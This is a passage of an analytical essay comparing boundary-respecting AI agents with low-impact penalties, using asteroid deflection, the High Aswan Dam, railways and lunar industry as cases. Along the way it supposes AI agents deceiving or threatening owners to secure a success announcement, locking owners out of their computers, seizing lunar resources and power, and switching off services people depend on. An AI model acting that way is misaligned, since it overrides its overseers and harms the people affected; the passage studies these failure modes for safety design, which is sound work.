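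Alice might get around this by working out general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", while still assuming that Bob is off. Alice would write these concepts into a second program, which could then go out, see Bob and help aim the laser. The second program might wrongly count letting the laser miss as part of low impact, although the designers could perhaps prevent this by exempting a successful deflection. A harder problem is that Alice might produce the concept "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on". In the worlds that affect Alice's score, this concept fits just as well as real low impact.

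People can see that the concept is artificial, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes all such concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented colour, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the prediction that emeralds found after that date will be blue. Armstrong and Levinstein leave this problem open.

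### Exempting the message or the success

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two routes that need only one AI. In one, the designers exempt the content of the AI's message, O, from the penalty. They add a device that prints a random message if the AI stays off, so that any message has at least a tiny chance of appearing without the AI. With V_w standing for one full set of values for the long list of facts, the penalty becomes

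R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The impact penalty compares a world in which the AI sent an output O with a world in which a random device happened to print the same O. If O is a pair of laser coordinates, engineers use them and the asteroid misses Earth in both worlds, so the AI is not penalized for the deflection. It would still be penalized for escaping from its computer, since the random device would not do that.

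The designers give up all protection against the message itself, so people have to check it. Two coordinates are easy to check because astronomers can calculate where the laser would point. A thousand-page spacecraft design could contain a dangerous flaw that people miss, and the penalty would not count any damage from building it.

The other route is to condition on an announcement of success. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a device picks one at random if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The designers put this announcement, A, in place of O in the formula. The world in which the AI gave good advice must then resemble the world in which the device happened to pick the best stock, a 1 in 1,000 chance. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because it makes likely a success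 that people could have had by luck. The designers do not tell the AI to bring about the announcement, since it could do that by deceiving or threatening the owners.

For an asteroid, A would be the announcement that it has missed Earth. If human engineers had a one-in-five chance of deflecting it on their own, the worlds in which they succeeded would be fairly ordinary, and the AI would have to keep its own world similar to them. If people had no way to deflect it, it would miss only in very unusual worlds, such as one where an unknown rock knocks it off course. Keeping the world similar to those would protect nobody, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X), the probability of the announcement without the AI, not to be too low. R also gives no protection when the plan fails, because both sides of the comparison assume success. If the AI's plan sends the asteroid into a different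 city, nobody announces a miss, so R doesn't count the damage.

### Work that takes years

With all three routes, the AI gives an answer and people or machines do the rest. That may be enough for a laser that needs aiming once, but a real deflection would probably take much longer. *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (Schweickart, 2008) estimates that the world would have to decide whether to deflect an asteroid at least 10 to 15 years before impact. This leaves time to prepare and fly a mission, and for a small change in the asteroid's speed to add up to a large change in its position. The operators would also have to measure how their push had changed the asteroid's path and correct it.

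NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) shows why AI agents could not skip measuring how an impact changes an asteroid's orbit. On 26 September 2022, the DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, each orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. Debris flying off the surface had given the asteroid an extra push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket.

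Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculate that the crash slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second along its orbit. They describe the effect of the debris with β, roughly the momentum the asteroid received divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. If the debris adds nothing, β is 1. For Dimorphos it was about 3.6, assuming the same density as Didymos, or between 2.2 and 4.9 over the range of densities they considered. Simulations and laboratory experiments had suggested values from about 1 to 6, so someone planning to hit an unfamiliar asteroid may not be able to predict even roughly how hard the push will be.

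Alice and Bob could not make the corrections themselves, because if Alice measured the asteroid's new orbit, it would learn that the laser had hit and could infer that Bob was on. People could instead start a new pair of AIs for each correction and give them the latest measurements. The new pair's baseline would already include the earlier push. But people would then be running the long project, and the AIs would only answer questions. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact even if each one's impact was small.

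An AI that ran the project itself for years would raise another problem. It calculates R using its own probability estimates, so changing how it makes those estimates could change what counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would avoid such changes, but they do not find it fully reassuring.

Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent would be most reluctant to deflect the asteroid when deflection was most urgent. An AUP agent compares firing now with doing nothing for one step. If it already controls the laser and has years to spare, firing now changes little, because it could still deflect the asteroid next month. But at the last moment when firing would still work, doing nothing means that the asteroid hits. If the impact would cut the attainable value of three auxiliary goals from 10 to 1 each, firing has a penalty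 of 27. With a scale of 3 and λ at 0.67, the agent then loses about 6 points by firing.

### The countries along the corridor

The boundary-respecting agent needs none of these arrangements to push an asteroid. Unless someone owns the asteroid, it is unclaimed territory like the empty crater, so the agent may move it, but it has difficulty respecting the boundaries of people on Earth.

When astronomers first predict an impact, they cannot say exactly where it will happen. The possible impact points form a strip across the Earth, called the risk corridor. A push makes the asteroid arrive slightly earlier or later, which moves the impact point along the corridor until it is off the planet. As a rule of thumb, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years ahead moves it by about 9,000 kilometres, more than the Earth's radius of 6,400. A push half as strong could leave it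 on course for the Earth but for a different country. Schweickart concludes that "Risk shifting is an inseparable element of risk elimination". (DART slowed the pair's orbit around the Sun by a little over 10 micrometres per second, according to Science News' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun*. By the same rule, that would move the pair only about ten kilometres in ten years.)

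The asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly made this a practical question. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile reported it in December 2024. A month later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, issued a warning. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3 per cent chance of impact. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and the blast could have caused damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact sites lay along a corridor crossing the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, and five days later further observations had reduced it to 0.004 per cent.

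An agent that committed to a push at the peak would have been moving a harmless asteroid, and a badly judged push can turn a miss into a hit. But waiting could also have been dangerous, because the asteroid was about to become too faint to observe until 2028. That would have left about four and a half years before the possible impact, far less than Schweickart's 10 to 15.

### Is shifting a risk a boundary crossing?

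If a half-finished deflection drops the asteroid on a town it would otherwise have missed, the agent has crossed the boundaries of everyone who dies there. The agent's push is one of the causes of the impact, so the agent can't claim that it merely failed to stop the asteroid. Davidad excuses an agent that withholds a cure because the disease is a separate cause, but that reason doesn't apply here. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) discusses this distinction between acts and omissions. It describes a view on which leaving an asteroid alone carries no blame, but anyone who diverts it is directly to blame for the harm where it lands.

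International law seems to lead to a similar answer. Mitchell (2021), in *State Liability for Orbital Modification of a Near-Earth Object*, imagines a corridor that lies entirely in state A. State A sends a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies close to the asteroid and slowly pulls it off course by gravity. The tractor shifts the corridor into state B but then fails, and the asteroid hits B. Mitchell concludes that A is liable to B even though it acted in good faith. Legal experts advising the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG, 2021) agree that the launching state would ordinarily be liable, although the causal link would be less clear if other factors had also affected the asteroid's path. But liability only provides compensation after the damage, and a boundary-respecting agent needs consent before it acts.

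It is harder to say whether a successful deflection crosses anyone's boundary if the people of B were in more danger for a few years but came to no harm. Critch's infiltration formula uses probabilities, so even a small chance of an impact there could slightly raise the total infiltration. But the formula would count A's original danger in the same way, regardless of who caused it. An agent that minimised total infiltration might therefore move the impact from a city to a village if it could not make the asteroid miss the Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists as an open question whether such a move would be legal if it reduced the overall damage. According to Kendal and colleagues, the consensus in SMPAG's legal discussions was that shifting risk between regions is "extremely problematic". The boundary-respecting agent could not move the impact to the village without the villagers'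 consent.

If every tiny risk counted as crossing a boundary, though, the agent could not launch a rocket, since rockets sometimes fall on people. Its rule therefore needs some threshold of risk, as it also does for dams. The agent could also plan the mission to keep the risk low. If it sends enough spacecraft to make the asteroid miss the Earth even with β at 1, a higher β only makes it miss by more. If the predicted impact point is in northern South America and the agent has a choice of direction, it can shift that point towards the Pacific, so that the asteroid is more likely to land in the sea if the deflection partly fails. A gravity tractor could then make small corrections to keep the asteroid out of a "keyhole", a small region near the Earth where gravity would bend its path into a later collision.

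The agent would need consent from the countries along any part of the corridor where the remaining risk exceeded the threshold, and a single refusal could stop the mission. It could not treat silence as agreement. SMPAG similarly holds that a state gives up its objection to an otherwise unlawful mission by requesting, joining or supporting it, but not by staying silent. Kendal and colleagues think a threatened country that could not rely on others would probably act alone, and it would have little use for an agent that waited for its neighbours' consent.

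Countries could reduce this problem by agreeing to the rules before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid. No country would yet know whether a deflection would protect it or shift risk onto it, so most would have good reason to consent. Schweickart recommended settling the procedures in advance for much the same reason. Countries can now discuss them through IAWN and SMPAG, but some belong to neither, and neither body can enforce its recommendations.

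## Building a railway or dam on inhabited land

A railway or dam usually needs land where people already live, whereas an asteroid in deep space belongs to nobody. A boundary-respecting agent has to ask each of these people for permission, and one refusal can stop the project. A low-impact agent doesn't have to ask anyone, so requiring an agent to respect boundaries may block more of these projects than penalizing its impact would.

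### The High Aswan Dam

In *Dams and Development* (2000), the World Commission on Dams counted more than 45,000 large dams, on which the world had spent about $2 trillion. Its members ranged from an engineer who had designed dams to a woman who had risked her life opposing one. The World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report* reprints the commission's estimate that dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people. Times Higher Education's *The tide turns on nature's 'master'* reports that Egypt's High Aswan Dam alone drove 100,000 people from their homes and that many were still refugees decades later.

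A boundary-respecting agent could have surveyed the Nile, designed the dam and negotiated with the people in the valley, but it would have needed their consent before flooding their homes. Assuming five people to a household, it would have needed about 20,000 separate agreements. The lake also reached into Sudan, whose government accepted the project in a 1959 treaty, but the agent would still have needed consent from the families who lived there.

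At a high μ, the low-impact agent would not have built the dam even if all 20,000 households had asked for it. The Nile has no dam in the baseline, so every field the dam irrigates and every house it powers adds to R, just as every home it floods does. These benefits can be very large. The Times Higher Education article notes that dams irrigate up to a sixth of the world's food production and generate about a fifth of its electricity.

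At a low μ, the agent would have built the dam whether or not the households agreed. Suppose the dam has a task score of 1 and an impact of 10, and evicting the last unwilling family adds 0.001 to the impact. With μ at 0.05, the dam scores about 0.5 and the eviction lowers that score by 0.00005. The boundary rule gives the family a veto, but the penalty only slightly discourages the eviction. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would not give them a veto either. It would penalize the agent for controlling the dam's water and electricity, but much less for handing a design to a ministry that then evicted everyone.

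On small projects, an impact penalty is often more permissive than a rule against crossing boundaries. A footbridge over a stream changes little, so a low-impact agent could build it, and might do so even if one pillar stood in the garden of somebody who objected. A boundary-respecting agent would have to move the pillar or give up the bridge. A low-impact agent could also easily make repairs that somebody else would soon have made. But if a crack is about to bring down a dam above a town, the baseline includes the flood, so mending the crack counts as an enormous change.

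### The arithmetic of unanimous consent

If n owners decide independently and each agrees with probability p, the chance that all agree is pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows, even when each owner is very likely to agree.

| Chance that each owner agrees | 100 owners | 1,000 owners | 20,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.0000002% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 14% |

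If 20,000 households decide independently, each one's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 29,000 for there to be an even chance that they all consent. In practice, neighbours talk to one another, and if they tend to agree or refuse together, unanimity is more likely than the table shows. Bargaining can make unanimity less likely. Once a railway company has bought 99 of 100 parcels, the last owner can ask for almost everything the finished line would be worth to the company, so owners who foresee this have a reason to wait and sell last.

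A flexible route helps a great deal. Suppose each owner agrees with probability 0.99. A single route of 100 parcels has a 37 per cent chance of full consent, but if the company plans five entirely separate routes of that length, the chance that at least one gets full consent is about 90 per cent. With 1,000 parcels on each of the five routes, that chance is only about 0.02 per cent. Small detours work much better on a long line. If the company can choose between two parcels with different owners at each of 1,000 points, the line is blocked only if both owners refuse at the same point. The probability of this is 1 in 10,000 at each point, so the chance of completing the line is about 90 per cent.

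A high-speed line cannot bend that freely, and a reservoir floods every house below its waterline. The agent could lower the water level, build a wall around a village, or look for another valley. Kader Asmal, who chaired the World Commission on Dams, wrote that he had seen dams that displaced no one, so the search would sometimes succeed.

Option contracts reduce the problem of the last owner. The company pays each owner a small sum now for the right to buy the land later at an agreed price, and it buys only if it can complete a whole route. It can take out options on several routes at once, so no owner knows that the project depends on their parcel. Higher prices can also persuade more owners to sell. Detours, options and better offers all respect boundaries, provided that the owners know what they are agreeing to. Developers sometimes buy land through intermediaries who hide the real buyer.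 The agent could not conceal the railway to keep prices down, because consent has to be for a stated purpose.

Compulsory purchase is different, because a government takes the land for a public purpose, whether or not the owner agrees, and pays them for it. One could argue that this crosses no boundary because the law creates property lines. A reader commenting on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad suggests that property boundaries depend on culture, local laws and customs, and that an AI system could simply adopt the ones the law protects. On this view, if the law transfers a field to the railway company, the former owner has no boundary there for the agent to cross.

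This approach works better for an empty field than for a home. A family that refuses to leave has to be carried out, which violates their bodily boundaries even if title to the land has been transferred. The approach would also let a government remove any protection it found inconvenient. A strict boundary-respecting agent could accept compulsory purchase only where the people affected had earlier agreed to be bound by it, for instance by joining an irrigation scheme whose rules allowed it. Most people have made no such agreement, and a government that can order evictions has little reason to choose an agent that won't carry them out.

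### Crossing and compensating

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a more permissive rule in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls it "cross and compensate". Under this rule, a person may cross someone's boundary without permission, and may plan to do so from the start, as long as they adequately compensate whoever's boundary they cross.

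Allowing builders to proceed without consent if they pay compensation would remove the arithmetic problem at Aswan, since nobody could veto the dam. Nozick saw problems with applying this rule everywhere. If the builder pays only enough to leave a family no worse off, the builder keeps the whole gain from the project, whereas a family free to refuse could have bargained for a share. People would also live in fear of some crossings, such as assault, even if they were sure to be compensated. Compensation may also be too low or never arrive. Green Left's *Report condemns dams' environmental impact* quotes the World Commission on Dams as finding that compensation and resettlement programmes were often inadequate.

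Paying a family after evicting them does not mean they agreed to the eviction, so an agent that followed Nozick's rule would not be respecting boundaries in the sense used here. But Nozick had a good reason to look for such a rule, because a ban on every uncompensated or unwanted crossing would forbid many other things besides dams.

### Dust, noise and small risks

A railway affects people well beyond the land it crosses. Building it raises dust, its trains make noise, and there is a small chance that one will derail into a house. Ordinary activities also affect other people. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) gives the example of a driver backing out of a driveway, whose exhaust leaves a few particles in a neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour's rights are absolute and she refuses any compensation, the driver is not permitted to take the car out.

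Sobel imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toasters that only makes people's skin itch once a year. On the traditional view of property rights, a trivial infringement is as strictly forbidden as a serious one, so it would take as much social good to justify the itch as to justify taking somebody's spare kidney. His *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* concludes that all fires threaten to become impermissible without the unanimous consent of everyone they might affect. Nozick accepted that the natural rights tradition sets no minimum harm for a violation, and that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. But he thought that prohibiting every uncompensated risk "would ill fit a picture of a free society".

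Railton's *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) argues that theories of this kind are too strict about pollution and may also be too lenient about risk. If a badly built dam stands above a town for fifty years and happens not to burst, it has damaged nobody's property, so a theory that prohibits only damage would permit it. Critch's infiltration measure handles this risk better because it uses probabilities, but it has more trouble with pollution because any dust that reaches a person's lungs counts as a leak.

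One answer is to permit leaks below some threshold. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, agrees that an AI forbidden to take any risk of serious harm could not act at all, but notes that any threshold will be arbitrary. A threshold also gives the AI no way to choose between two forbidden acts. Suppose an agent running an overfull dam has to open one of two gates, and one would flood a farm and the other a town. A rule that forbids both gives the agent no basis for choosing the farm.

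A threshold also lets small harms add up. If each project may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on a resident, 10,000 projects together could impose a risk of about 1 per cent. Critch's formula does not prevent this by itself, whether it uses the average leak over time or the maximum. Suppose railway dust leaks 0.01 units into a neighbour at each of 1,000 moments, while an explosion leaks 5 units once. The maximum is 0.01 for the dust and 5 for the explosion. The average is also 0.01 for the dust, but only 0.005 for the explosion. Both scores for the dust stay the same if it continues for a million moments. A running total would count the extra dust, but even an agent that leaked almost nothing at each moment would eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

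Davidad's definition of piercing a boundary suggests a less arbitrary limit, based on whether an influence falls outside the conditions in which people normally live. But he measures piercing against the world as it is. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he says that pouring more concrete around a person who is already effectively imprisoned would not add to the violation. By the same reasoning, an agent might be freer to pollute a city whose air was already filthy, and each new factory would make the next one look more normal.

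Sobel prefers to grade infringements by size, so that a small one needs less social good to justify it than a large one. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* relays Mulkeen's objection that rights would then give way to social utility, which is what defenders of rights want to avoid. In an AI agent, grading every crossing would amount to a penalty, U = u − μR, with R counting only boundary crossings. A sufficiently valuable dam could then again outweigh the rights of the last family in the valley. Designers could grade only minor crossings, such as dust and noise, and keep the veto for evictions and injuries. That seems the most workable arrangement, but somebody has to decide which crossings are minor, and those still need a cumulative limit.

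### Unforeseeable harm

Even a quiet, clean railway will eventually harm people in ways that nobody can predict. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use such effects to argue against two widely held moral principles: that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, and that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equally large benefit. The boundary rule includes extreme versions of both, since it forbids the agent from crossing boundaries but never requires it to help.

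Their argument begins with somebody driving to the supermarket for milk. The car slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and then affects when other people have children. Over generations, the trip changes who exists and who dies in road accidents. It probably prevents about as many deaths as it causes, but according to the two principles the lives saved do not make up for the lives lost. If the driver had stayed at home, they would only have allowed whatever deaths occurred, rather than causing them.

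MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling enchanted dice that pay the player a dollar and either save a life or kill someone. The player has no reason to expect one outcome more than the other. Anyone who accepts the principles should refuse to roll, and for the same reason should do as little as possible in daily life. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the principles. A boundary-respecting agent that counted all its distant effects would face the same problem every time it ran a train.

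One reply is to disregard harms that are too improbable to foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer by imagining a button that modestly benefits its user but has a chance, just below the cutoff, of killing one person. If the user learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, they clearly ought to reconsider, so a single cutoff cannot be right for harms of every size. Another reply is that later harms are the responsibility of whoever directly causes them, such as a careless driver born because of the milk trip. MacAskill and Mogensen respond that a dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator is still involved in the killings the dictator orders. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people may blame an arms dealer but not every supply chain that made a murder possible, so ordinary moral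 judgement must use a narrower idea of cause.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) gives the reply that best suits a boundary-respecting agent, and D'Alessandro thinks it is correct. Unruh holds that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour did not increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. Nobody can identify anyone whom the trip to the supermarket made more likely to die a century later, so the driver may go. The railway's dust predictably raises the risk of illness for people beside the track, so this exemption does not cover it. An agent using Unruh's test could therefore act while still being held responsible for its pollution.

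The test becomes harder to apply when a project both raises and lowers the same person's risk. A dam might reduce a town's yearly chance of a deadly flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, with the remaining risk coming from the dam itself. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among its passengers. They think it would be wrong for a community to use this ambulance, even if it gave everyone there a better chance of survival. If they are right, the agent must still ask the town for consent even when the dam lowers the overall risk.

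An agent designed to limit its own harms would not necessarily stay passive either. D'Alessandro considers an AI that follows a rule to minimise the violations it will commit over time. If such an agent expected its owners to make it clear fifty valleys by force for dams, it might lock them out of their computers, because one violation now would prevent fifty later. Here the agent would be preventing its own violations, whereas the danger in the vaccination case was that it would police other people's. To prevent the lockout, the designers have to forbid the agent from committing any violation at the time it acts, not tell it to keep its lifetime total low.

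### The people downstream

The boundary rule can stop a dam to protect one house in the valley but may overlook far more people downstream. *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income* (Minard, 2010) describes research led by Brian Richter of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, which found that dams had badly harmed hundreds of millions of people who were already poor. Many farmers in Africa had relied on yearly floods to water their fields for free, until dams held the water back. An agent could cause such losses without entering anyone's house or touching anyone's body.

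Davidad accepts that his definition has this gap. When a reader asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources without touching her would pierce her boundary, he answered "almost surely not". He therefore wants designers to supplement the boundary rules with a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit to live in. In his dialogue with Lakin, he also agrees that protecting boundaries is not enough for safety.

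Another participant suggested drawing boundaries widely enough to include property rights. A farmer would then have a claim against whoever destroyed her crops. But most people buy their food from others, and the reader who had asked the question pointed out that "my food sources are not my property". A right to river water might protect the farmers below a dam, but only where the law grants them one.

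Constructive goals cover these people more directly. If the agent has to keep clean water available to everyone, it cannot dry out the lower river to fill a reservoir. But these goals can conflict with boundaries. When the World Commission on Dams published its report, one person in five lacked safe drinking water, and in some places a dam may be the cheapest way to provide it. The agent may evict the family in the valley if the water goal takes priority over the boundary; otherwise it has to find another source, and people may go thirsty while it looks. Davidad's list is meant to be short, but the designers would still have to rank its items and decide how much water is enough.

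### When the agent stops maintaining things

Once a city depends on an agent's dam, the agent can do great harm by stopping work. This is a smaller version of the earlier objection about an AI that takes over the economy and then abandons it. If withholding a benefit is never a violation, the agent is allowed to switch off the water pumps at any time. D'Alessandro describes a related danger, in which an AI permissibly acquires a large share of the resources that civilisation needs and refuses to sell them at affordable prices. He points out that theories based on self-ownership have long had the same problem with monopolists, and he doubts that they offer a simple route to safe AI.

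Promises provide a partial answer. Suppose the city let the agent replace its old waterworks on the condition that the agent keep its promise to run the new ones for fifty years. If the agent leaves after ten years, it has gone beyond what the city agreed to, and the city's consent to the replacement is no longer valid. The agent should keep the pumps running or hand them over in working order to people who know how to operate them.

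This answer covers only people the agent made promises to. A family that moved to the city later, or a neighbouring town that came to rely on the same water, may have no agreement with it. A company might also write its contracts to let the agent leave at a month's notice. Designers could add a rule that the agent must not let people become dependent on it without a workable way to replace it, but such a rule goes beyond respecting boundaries and resembles one of Davidad's constructive goals.

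The dam wall is an easier case than the pumps, because switching off the pumps only ends a supply. If the agent stops maintaining the wall and it fails, the agent's own reservoir floods people's homes, which is a boundary crossing with or without a promise. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a similar case, in which an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Lying still seems to count as killing, even though it involves doing nothing. An agent that has stored a lake above a town has less excuse than that person, because it put the water there on purpose.

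The low-impact agent's behaviour depends on its baseline. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, that world has no reservoir, so a flood from the failed wall counts as a large impact. As with the abandoned economy, AUP would not penalize the agent for doing nothing, even on the day the wall gives way.

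## Industry in space and other unclaimed places

Nobody lives on the Moon, so a boundary-respecting agent could build there without the thousands of agreements that the Aswan dam would have needed. It could dig mines, smelt metal and cover whole plains with solar panels. Lunar rock and empty craters have no boundaries, so even digging a million pits would cross none, and the size of the project is no objection to it.

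This argument fits the examples in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022), although Critch does not make it himself. One example is a national border that separates a state from international waters, which suggests that the waters lie inside no state's boundary. The high seas are a harder case than the Moon because fish live there, and Davidad gives some weight to the boundaries of animals, which would include a fish's skin. Deserts also have animals, and sometimes nomads. The Moon has no inhabitants, so it suits a boundary-respecting agent better than almost anywhere on Earth. The agent could take large steps there and finish the job without waiting for anyone. It would also have no disadvantage against an unconstrained rival, as long as there was room for everybody.

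### Why a low-impact agent would refuse

If R compares a long list of facts with the baseline, the result depends on which facts the designers chose. If all the facts concern the Earth, a factory on the far side of the Moon that sent nothing home would have almost no measured impact, but it would also be useless to people. Once it began shipping cheap metal to Earth, it would change prices, trade and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R would grow with its success. If the list also includes facts about the Moon, mining there would incur a penalty from the first pit.

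Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing what it could go on to achieve, not for disturbing rock as such. In Turner's example, rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change but would hardly affect what the agent could achieve. AUP would penalize building a lunar factory, though, because its metal and electricity would make the agent better able to achieve nearly any goal.

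Turner considers an agent that makes paperclips and loses reward for changes in its own power. He expects it to find some narrow way to make production more efficient, rather than sit idle, build lots of factories or copy itself. Moving the factories to the Moon would not avoid the penalty, because it depends on what the factories let the agent do, not on whose land they occupy.

This is the idea behind AUP, but the formula that Turner and colleagues tested may be more lenient. It compares acting now with waiting for one step, so if a step is a month, an agent that can already build on the Moon gains only a month's lead by starting today. Suppose that lead raises the attainable value of every auxiliary goal by 1 per cent. With λ at 0.67, the agent would lose 0.0067 points that month, or about 0.8 points if the same happened every month for ten years. If the penalty instead compared the finished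 factory with an empty Moon, and the factory made the agent a hundred times as capable, the agent would lose 0.67 × 99, or about 66 points. A project that earned the agent 0.01 points a month would earn it 1.2 points over the ten years, so the agent would go ahead under the tested formula and refuse under the stricter comparison.

The designers could also lower the penalty gradually until the agent chooses a reasonable plan, as Turner suggests. This avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, say, ten times as much power as reasonable plans do. That gap may exist when the task is to make paperclips more efficiently. But an industry covering much of the Moon might give the agent more power than a catastrophe requires. Any penalty weak enough to allow the industry would then also allow a catastrophe.

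A good reason to accept the refusal comes from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), which argues that agents with most goals would do better by gaining power and resources, and that agents with badly specified goals would compete with people for them. It retells Marvin Minsky's story of an agent that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Respecting boundaries would stop an agent from doing this to the Earth, but not to the Moon, which is unclaimed.

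People would be safe from those computers for as long as the boundary rule worked. If the designers had made a mistake in the rule, or somebody later removed it, the agent could use its mines, power stations and rockets against anyone on Earth, including the developers of a rival AI, and people could hardly reach the equipment. A penalty on gaining ability limits the damage from a faulty boundary rule, but it also rules out most of the lunar industry. As with the dam, an AUP agent could still hand its plans to somebody else with little penalty.

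### Enough, and as good

The philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can come to own something that belonged to nobody by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Someone who drinks from a river doesn't wrong the next person, who still has a whole river.

An agent that will eventually take everything can still meet Locke's condition for most of that time, because it leaves plenty for others until near the end. If a 100-tonne factory built one copy of itself a year out of lunar rock, and every copy did the same, the factories would have used roughly a billionth of the Moon's mass after 30 years and about 5 per cent after 55. They would use up the rest before the end of the sixtieth year.

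Nozick noticed a problem with applying the condition strictly. If nobody may take the last crater because that leaves none for others, then taking the second-last crater was also wrong, because it left the next person without one they were allowed to take. The same reasoning applies to every earlier crater, back to the first. He proposed a weaker condition, under which taking something may deprive others of the chance to take similar things but must not leave them worse off overall than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. Cheap metal from the Moon would count as making them better off.

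On the Moon, this weaker condition requires very little. Most people get little from an unowned Moon besides moonlight and tides, so an agent that left those alone could take nearly everything else and owe nobody anything. G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), objected that Nozick considers only one alternative, in which the thing stays unowned. Suppose a group of poorer countries would have built their own lunar industry ten years later. Because of the agent, they lose everything they would have earned, but the condition is still met because they are no worse off than if the Moon had stayed unowned. Nozick's condition needs a baseline, just as an impact penalty does, and the one he chose allows the agent to take the Moon's resources without compensating these countries.

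Cohen also asked why we should assume the world starts out unowned rather than jointly owned by everyone. If the Moon belonged to all eight billion people and each had a veto, the agent would need far more agreements than it did at Aswan. Hillel Steiner and others have argued that each person is entitled to an equal share of natural resources. Under that view, the agent could build, but only on its owners' share or on land for which they had paid everyone else.

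The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not fully match any of these views. In the text published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), Article II says that outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. Article I lets all states explore and use outer space freely, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. An agent could therefore work in a crater, but its work would not make the crater part of any country. States are also responsible for what their private companies do in space and liable for damage from their space objects, according to UNOOSA's summary.

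The treaty leaves open how much use is too much. Other states could still land near a factory in one crater, but factories in every crater would leave them nowhere to land, even if the owner claimed no territory. A 2015 United States law lets American companies own the material they extract in space. Under that approach, an agent could remove the Moon piece by piece without claiming the ground. So the Moon is unclaimed under the boundary rule, but the treaty gives other countries an interest in it that the rule would not cover.

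The rule also fails to protect people who are not yet born. They have no bodies or homes for the agent to enter, and nobody can ask for their consent. If the agent uses up the Moon's ice this century, people in the next century will have none, but the agent will not have crossed any boundary of theirs. Locke's condition could protect them if "others" included future people. But taking any amount of a nonrenewable resource leaves less for them, so the designers would have to decide how much each generation may use.

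### Blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight

Suppose an agent builds solar collectors in space that block 1 per cent of the sunlight on its way to Earth. The collectors touch nobody and float where nobody lives. Their effect on the Earth is simple to estimate. Spread evenly over the whole globe, day and night, sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the rest, so the loss is

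0.01 × 340 × 0.7 ≈ 2.4 watts per square metre

In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated the human-caused change in the Earth's energy balance between 1750 and 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre. The collectors would have nearly nine-tenths of that effect in the opposite direction, eventually cooling the planet by about 1.8 °C if the climate responds as strongly as the IPCC's central estimate. Some people might welcome this in a warming world, but farmers in cold countries could lose their harvests.

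Critch's infiltration measure would not detect the problem, because darkness and cold reach a person through the usual channels, her eyes and skin, and she notices a failed harvest when she finds the shop empty. Davidad's constructive goals, such as providing food, might stop the agent, but only because they go beyond respecting boundaries.

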